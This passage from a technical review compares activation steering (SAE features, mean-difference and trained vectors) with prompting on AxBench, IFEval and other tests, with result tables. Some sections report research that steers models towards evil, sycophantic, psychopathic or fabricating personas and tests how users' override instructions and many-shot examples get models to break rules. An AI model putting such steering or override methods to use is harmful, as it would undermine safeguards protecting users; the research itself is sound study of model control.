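With two classes, this is $2\,(1 - P(T \mid z))\,(c_T - c_{\text{other}})$. Each step therefore moves along the difference between the class means, as in mean-difference steering, but the steps shrink as the features approach the target class. The main novelty is adapting the steering strength to each answer.

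The DENSE-OPT baseline makes the same adjustment directly on the queries, without an SAE. The table compares the two methods' success rates, in percent, on a planning task in which the model had to write the shortest, safest or longest path through a grid.

| Model and goal | Few-shot prompting | Mean-difference vector | DENSE-OPT | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shortest | 29.3 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 55.5 |
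| Qwen3-4B, safest | 3.7 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, longest | 3.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, shortest | 12.1 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 38.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini, safest | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, longest | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shortest | 26.9 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safest | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, longest | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

On Qwen's safest paths, success rose from 4.2% with the mean-difference vector, which acts on the residual stream, to 14.8% with DENSE-OPT and 15.2% when the SAE was added. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came without the SAE features. Across all nine results, the SAE added 0.7 points on average, and every difference favored it, so a small real benefit is plausible. The SAE had a somewhat clearer effect on validity, reducing the share of paths that broke the grid's rules by up to 6.6 points.

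The features helped more in a second task, where Phi-3 Mini wrote feedback on C++ code at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. With SAE features, 25% to 27% of replies reached the intended level, depending on the judge, compared with 21% for DENSE-OPT, 22% to 25% for the mean-difference vector, and about 17% expected from guessing.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also scored this feedback with AxBench's three ratings. Steering with SAE features had the highest overall score on five of the six levels. At the "understand" level, it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for DENSE-OPT and 0.752 for the mean-difference vector. The other studies use their own scores, so these are the only results for such combined methods on AxBench's scale. They can't go into AxBench's ranking because they cover six styles of feedback, not the concepts in Concept500, and come from a model fine-tuned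 for the task.

A third test, on truthful answers to misleading questions, used only DENSE-OPT, which does not need an SAE. It beat three fixed steering vectors while changing the model's predictions far less. The same study reports low scores for SAE-SSV, but it replaces that method's trained vector with a simple difference of feature means in the queries, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the original method works.

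### Steering only some tokens

Most of these methods apply their vector at every token. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) builds a direction from the features that differ most between two sets of texts. It then applies the direction to a fixed share of tokens, such as half, and compares rules for choosing them.

Their simpler rule, CFP, measures how far the current activation lies along the desired direction and steers only if the value falls below a threshold. The other, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. If $e_t$ is the shortfall from a chosen level at token $t$, CLABS keeps a running average

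$$\bar{e}_t = (1 - \beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

and steers with probability $p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose $p_0 = 0.3$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$, $\kappa_i = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A single shortfall of 1 after a run of zeros gives a probability of 0.55, while the same shortfall at the end of a long run of ones gives 0.7.

The researchers tested both rules, CFP and CLABS, on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering them to reduce toxicity or induce fear or sadness. When they steered the fewest tokens, choosing them with either rule changed the output two to three times as much as choosing them at random. Steering about half the tokens with CLABS produced roughly 90% of the emotional shift that came from steering all of them.

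CLABS also degraded the text less than steering at every token. When Gemma answered ordinary instructions while being steered away from toxicity, its perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2 with steering at every token, but only to 23.9 with CLABS on half the tokens. Two judge models rated the CLABS answers better than unsteered ones about 56% of the time, compared with 43% to 45% for steering at every token and 42% to 46% for a safety prompt. Both gates also shifted toxicity and emotion more than prompting did, except at the smallest budgets. But that comparison used base models, which have had no instruction training, so it is a weak test of prompting.

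Neither rule needs the SAE once the direction exists, since each only compares the activation with a fixed vector. The same rules could switch a mean-difference vector on and off. Eshraghi and colleagues used the same direction with every rule, so the improvement comes from the timing of the steering, and a dense vector might benefit just as much.

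## Why prompting scores highest

Steering with a vector requires choosing a direction, a layer, a strength and sometimes which tokens to steer. AxBench's prompting baseline requires none of these choices and averages 0.894, more than five times the score of SAE features. Researchers have suggested several reasons for this lead, and a few experiments from 2025 and 2026 help distinguish between them.

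### How AxBench writes its prompts

For each concept, Wu and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini to write a prompt that tells another model to include content related to it. They specify that replies should refer to the concept even if doing so doesn't answer the question or "seems out of context". GPT-4o-mini may also add examples of the behavior. The benchmark then places this prompt before the user's instruction.

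One published prompt, for the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", instructs the model to include the concept in every reply and suggests that a question about the weather could lead to the joy of a sunny day. When asked to explain natural selection, the prompted 9B model compares nature to a sculptor, then describes how birds with better beaks leave more offspring. The judge gave this reply 1 for concept, 2 for instruct and 2 for fluency, making the overall score 1.5.

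Steering with the SAE feature for the same concept produced a reply that calls natural selection "a resounding success" and praises its participants and attendees, as if describing a conference. It scored 1, 1 and 2, or 1.2 overall. The reply has the right mood and mentions variation and adaptation, but it explains very little.

A steering method can use 70 rated replies per concept to find a good steering strength, while prompting has no strength to tune. The prompting baseline uses a single untested prompt written by GPT-4o-mini, so a person who revised the prompt after reading a few replies might get a higher score.

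### Instruction training and model size

The most obvious explanation is that Google trained these models to follow instructions, and a steering prompt is an instruction. Larger models generally follow instructions better, so prompting should improve with size. The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE average barely changed, from 0.164 to 0.166. DiffMean also barely changed, LoReFT rose slightly and LoRA fell.

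Most of prompting's improvement from the 2B to the 9B model came from the concept rating. The 9B model left out the requested concept less often than the 2B model did, as we would expect if it were better at following instructions. A general improvement in writing is a less likely cause, because steering with SAE features scored almost no higher on the 9B model.

Prompting scored even higher on Gemma 3, but Wu, Yu and colleagues used an easier test for those models. On that test, prompting scored only 0.061 higher on the 27B model than on the 12B model.

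Steering vectors can also score higher on larger models. At layer 20, the score of the best single vectors from Wu, Yu and colleagues rose 47%, from 0.606 on the 2B model to 0.892 on the 9B model, the same percentage increase as prompting's. The increase was only 18% when using the better layer of each model. A fixed vector can evidently steer a larger model well if the vector is well trained.

A direct test of this explanation would compare prompting and steering on the same model before and after instruction training, but AxBench steers only instruction-trained models. Eshraghi and colleagues used base models, and their gated steering shifted toxicity and emotion more than prompting did in most cases. That result fits the explanation, but their tasks and steering methods differed too much from AxBench's to show how much of prompting's lead comes from instruction training.

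### What a prompt does to the activations

Steering with a fixed vector adds the same amount at every token, whether or not the concept fits there. A prompt works through attention, where each token's activation affects how much it draws on earlier tokens, including those in the prompt. In a reply about places to take photographs, a prompt about bridges might have a large effect just before the model names a place and almost none in the middle of a common phrase.

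Heyman and Vandeputte measured this effect by running the same reply through a model twice, with and without the steering prompt. The difference between the two activations at token $i$,

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{prompted}} - h_i^{\text{unprompted}},$$

is the change that a steering method would have to make to reproduce the prompt's effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, with prompts that asked for sycophancy, the change was large at some tokens and very small at others. They saw the same pattern with other traits and models.

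They then built a steering method that can vary its strength in a similar way:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot u + b)\, z .$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $u$ and $b$ form a small detector that sets the strength based on the current activation. If the detector outputs 0 at one token and 3 at another, the method adds nothing at the first and $3\alpha z$ at the second. Heyman and Vandeputte trained some versions to make the example replies more likely and others to match the activations that a prompt produces. The table gives each version's AxBench scores with interventions at layer 20 or at every layer.

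| Layers steered | Strength | Training goal | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fixed | Likely replies | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| One | Varies by token | Likely replies | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One | Fixed | Prompted activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One | Varies by token | Prompted activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All | Fixed | Likely replies | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| All | Varies by token | Likely replies | 0.690 | 0.827 |
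| All | Fixed | Prompted activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All | Varies by token | Prompted activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | – | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Varying the strength by token raised the score in six of eight comparisons, but by only 0.04 on average. Steering every layer instead of one raised it in all eight, by an average of 0.25. A prompt also acts at every layer, because the attention heads in each layer can attend to it. On this benchmark, prompting's advantage seems to come more from acting at every layer than from affecting some tokens more than others, although steering every layer also adds many trainable values, which may explain part of the gain.

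Training a vector to match prompted activations helped a lot on the 9B model but often hurt on the 2B model. A likely reason is that the 2B model follows steering prompts less reliably, so its prompted activations are a worse target.

Selective steering mattered much more when the model had to follow format instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte used questions from IFEval and removed the format instruction from the prompt, so that steering had to supply it. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the requirement. All the vectors here were trained to make the example replies more likely.

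| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, fixed strength | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, varies by token | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, fixed strength | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, varies by token | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

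At a single layer, the fixed vector had almost no effect on three of the four models, while the varying vector came much closer to prompting. Following a format often means doing something at particular points in the reply, such as starting a new section, so it makes sense that timing matters more here than for mentioning bridges. But Heyman and Vandeputte didn't tune the steering strength in this test. The supervised steering vector in AxBench failed when its training strength was fixed at 1, and the fixed vectors here may have had the same problem.

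### Whether vectors push activations out of their normal range

Prompting may also do less damage because the model still computes its activations from text, as it did in training. Adding a vector can produce an activation that no text would, and the later layers may process it badly.

Heyman and Vandeputte provide some indirect evidence for this. They compared the change $\Delta_i^{X}$ made by a steering method with the change made by a prompt:

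$$E_i = \frac{\|\Delta_i - \Delta_i^{X}\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}.$$

An error of 0 means that the method reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, and an unsteered model scores 1. Suppose a prompt changes one activation by $(6, 8)$ and the next by $(0.6, 0.8)$. A fixed vector of $(3.3, 4.4)$ has the same direction as both changes and the average of their lengths. It misses each change by a distance of 4.5. Dividing by the lengths of the changes, 10 and 1, gives errors of 0.45 at the first token and 4.5 at the second. The average error is about 2.5, which is worse than the unsteered model's score.

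Real vectors showed the same pattern. On the sycophancy test, methods that steer a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the later layers partly correct the change. The varying method that steers every layer and learns from prompted activations did best. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the original prompt's effect more closely than other prompts asking for the same trait did.

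This measures the distance from prompted activations rather than from the model's activations during training, so it doesn't directly test the explanation. The effect on arithmetic fits the explanation better. In Bao and colleagues' tests, prompting the 9B model to include a concept lowered its accuracy on school mathematics only slightly, while steering with a vector at every token almost destroyed that accuracy. But steering might have ruined the calculations by repeatedly introducing an irrelevant concept, without moving the activations outside their normal range.

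### Prompts and vectors in one model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both methods as ways to change how strongly a model believes that a concept applies. They write $c$ for the concept, $c'$ for its absence and $x$ for the prompt, and split the log odds of the concept into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

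The first term on the right is the model's prior belief, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Steering changes the prior by an amount proportional to the vector's strength. Each new example in the prompt adds evidence, but less than the one before.

Because the effects of examples and a steering vector add up, a small change can suddenly switch the model's behavior. Suppose the log odds start at −6, a probability of about 0.2%. Examples that add 4 raise the probability to 12%, and so does a vector that adds 4. Together they bring the log odds to 2 and the probability to 88%.

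The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas that the model would normally reject, such as a psychopathic one. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt and steered with mean-difference vectors at various strengths. They then asked the model whether it would make a given statement and measured the probability that its answer matched the persona. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98.

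This is good evidence that prompts and vectors can influence the same choice in similar ways, and it counts against the idea that a vector can't affect what a prompt changes. But a yes-or-no answer can't become irrelevant or incoherent, and these failures greatly lowered steering's score on AxBench. Bigelow and colleagues also used prompts with many examples, whereas AxBench relies mainly on a written instruction. Bigelow's model explains how either method can introduce a concept, but not why prompting does less damage to the rest of the reply.

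### Concepts that words can specify

AxBench's task also suits prompting because a sentence can describe it completely. GPT-4o-mini writes the prompt from the same concept label that the judge uses to rate the reply, so a label that misdescribes the SAE feature lowers the feature's score but not the prompt's.

A short prompt can also elicit a lot of detail. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts on five categories of behavior. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

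The study suggests that vectors don't reliably supply knowledge or a complex identity that isn't already active in the context. A prompt that only names a public figure lets the model retrieve what it learned in training about the person's life, views and way of speaking. A single direction would have to trigger all of this without the name. A trait such as cheerfulness has fewer separate parts, so one direction may be enough.

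Steering vectors have a similar limit on some of IFEval's format instructions. A prompt can ask for two sections or three, but a vector trained for "multiple sections" can't specify how many. Five of the instruction types need such details. When Heyman and Vandeputte excluded those five types, their varying method overtook prompting on two of the four models when it steered one layer, and on three when it steered every layer.

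### Whether the comparison is fair

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. Gemma received no training in writing well while a program adds a decoder direction to its activations. But they concede that the comparison is important for most practical applications.

Prompting benefits from the model's training, but someone who wants a model to mention bridges has no reason to handicap it for that. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to find out whether steering is a realistic alternative to the tools people already use, so they had to include prompting.

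The objection is stronger if the aim is to judge the SAE itself. A feature could represent a concept accurately and still score below a prompt, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the quality of the dictionary. Comparisons with DiffMean and ReFT-r1 are more informative because those methods also change activations directly, which the model was never trained to handle. ReFT-r1 still scored more than three times as high as SAE features, so an advantage unique to prompting can't explain the SAE's low score.

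### Where the lead shrinks or reverses

Several trained steering methods match or beat prompting on AxBench's concepts, especially on the 2B model. In Heyman and Vandeputte's table, the best method scores 0.140 higher than prompting on that model and 0.045 higher on the 9B model. Its replies contain more of the concept, but on the 2B model they are noticeably less relevant to the instruction. All of these methods, however, learn from example replies.

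Prompting also works less well for some behaviors that developers train models to avoid. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and compared the methods at the point where their replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The scores are averages over the three traits, and a higher score means more of the trait.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
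|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, fixed strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to match the activations that prompting produces. The best version is level with prompting on the two Llama models and clearly ahead on Qwen. It can beat the prompts it imitates possibly because failed replies were removed from its training data. The mean-difference vector is far behind, as it is on AxBench.

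Prompting usually beats trained vectors by more when removing a concept than when adding one, but it can lose to them when the user tells the model to ignore the prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests that invited a concept, then told the model to avoid it or steered against it. They scored the replies as in AxBench, but replaced the concept rating $c$ with $2 - c$. In a second test, they used 20 simple rules, and the user told the model to ignore the instruction to avoid the behavior. The table compares prompting with their RePS vectors, at layer 20 for the 9B model.

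| Test and method | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, prompt | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Ordinary requests, vector | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| User resists, prompt before the request | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| User resists, prompt after the request | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| User resists, vector | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting wins on ordinary requests but loses badly when the user resists, and it does worse on the larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model's skill at following instructions, which normally helps prompting but also makes the model follow the user's instruction to ignore the earlier one. The vector's score falls with model size too, and at layer 31 of the 9B model it was only 0.518, slightly below the score for the prompt placed before the request.

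They also tried to get the 12B model to break the rule by showing it a long series of example answers that did so. As the number of examples grew, the vector held up much better than a prompt placed before the request. A prompt placed after the request did about as well as the vector, but the model tended to repeat the prompt's wording in its reply. If Bigelow and colleagues are right that examples add evidence while a vector makes a fixed shift, enough examples should overcome the vector as well.

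Users can also combine the two methods. On the format instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte added their varying single-layer vector to a model that already had the instruction in its prompt. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3 Mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. The replies became less coherent on all four models, by 0.2 points on Gemma-2-9B and by 6 points on Mistral 7B.
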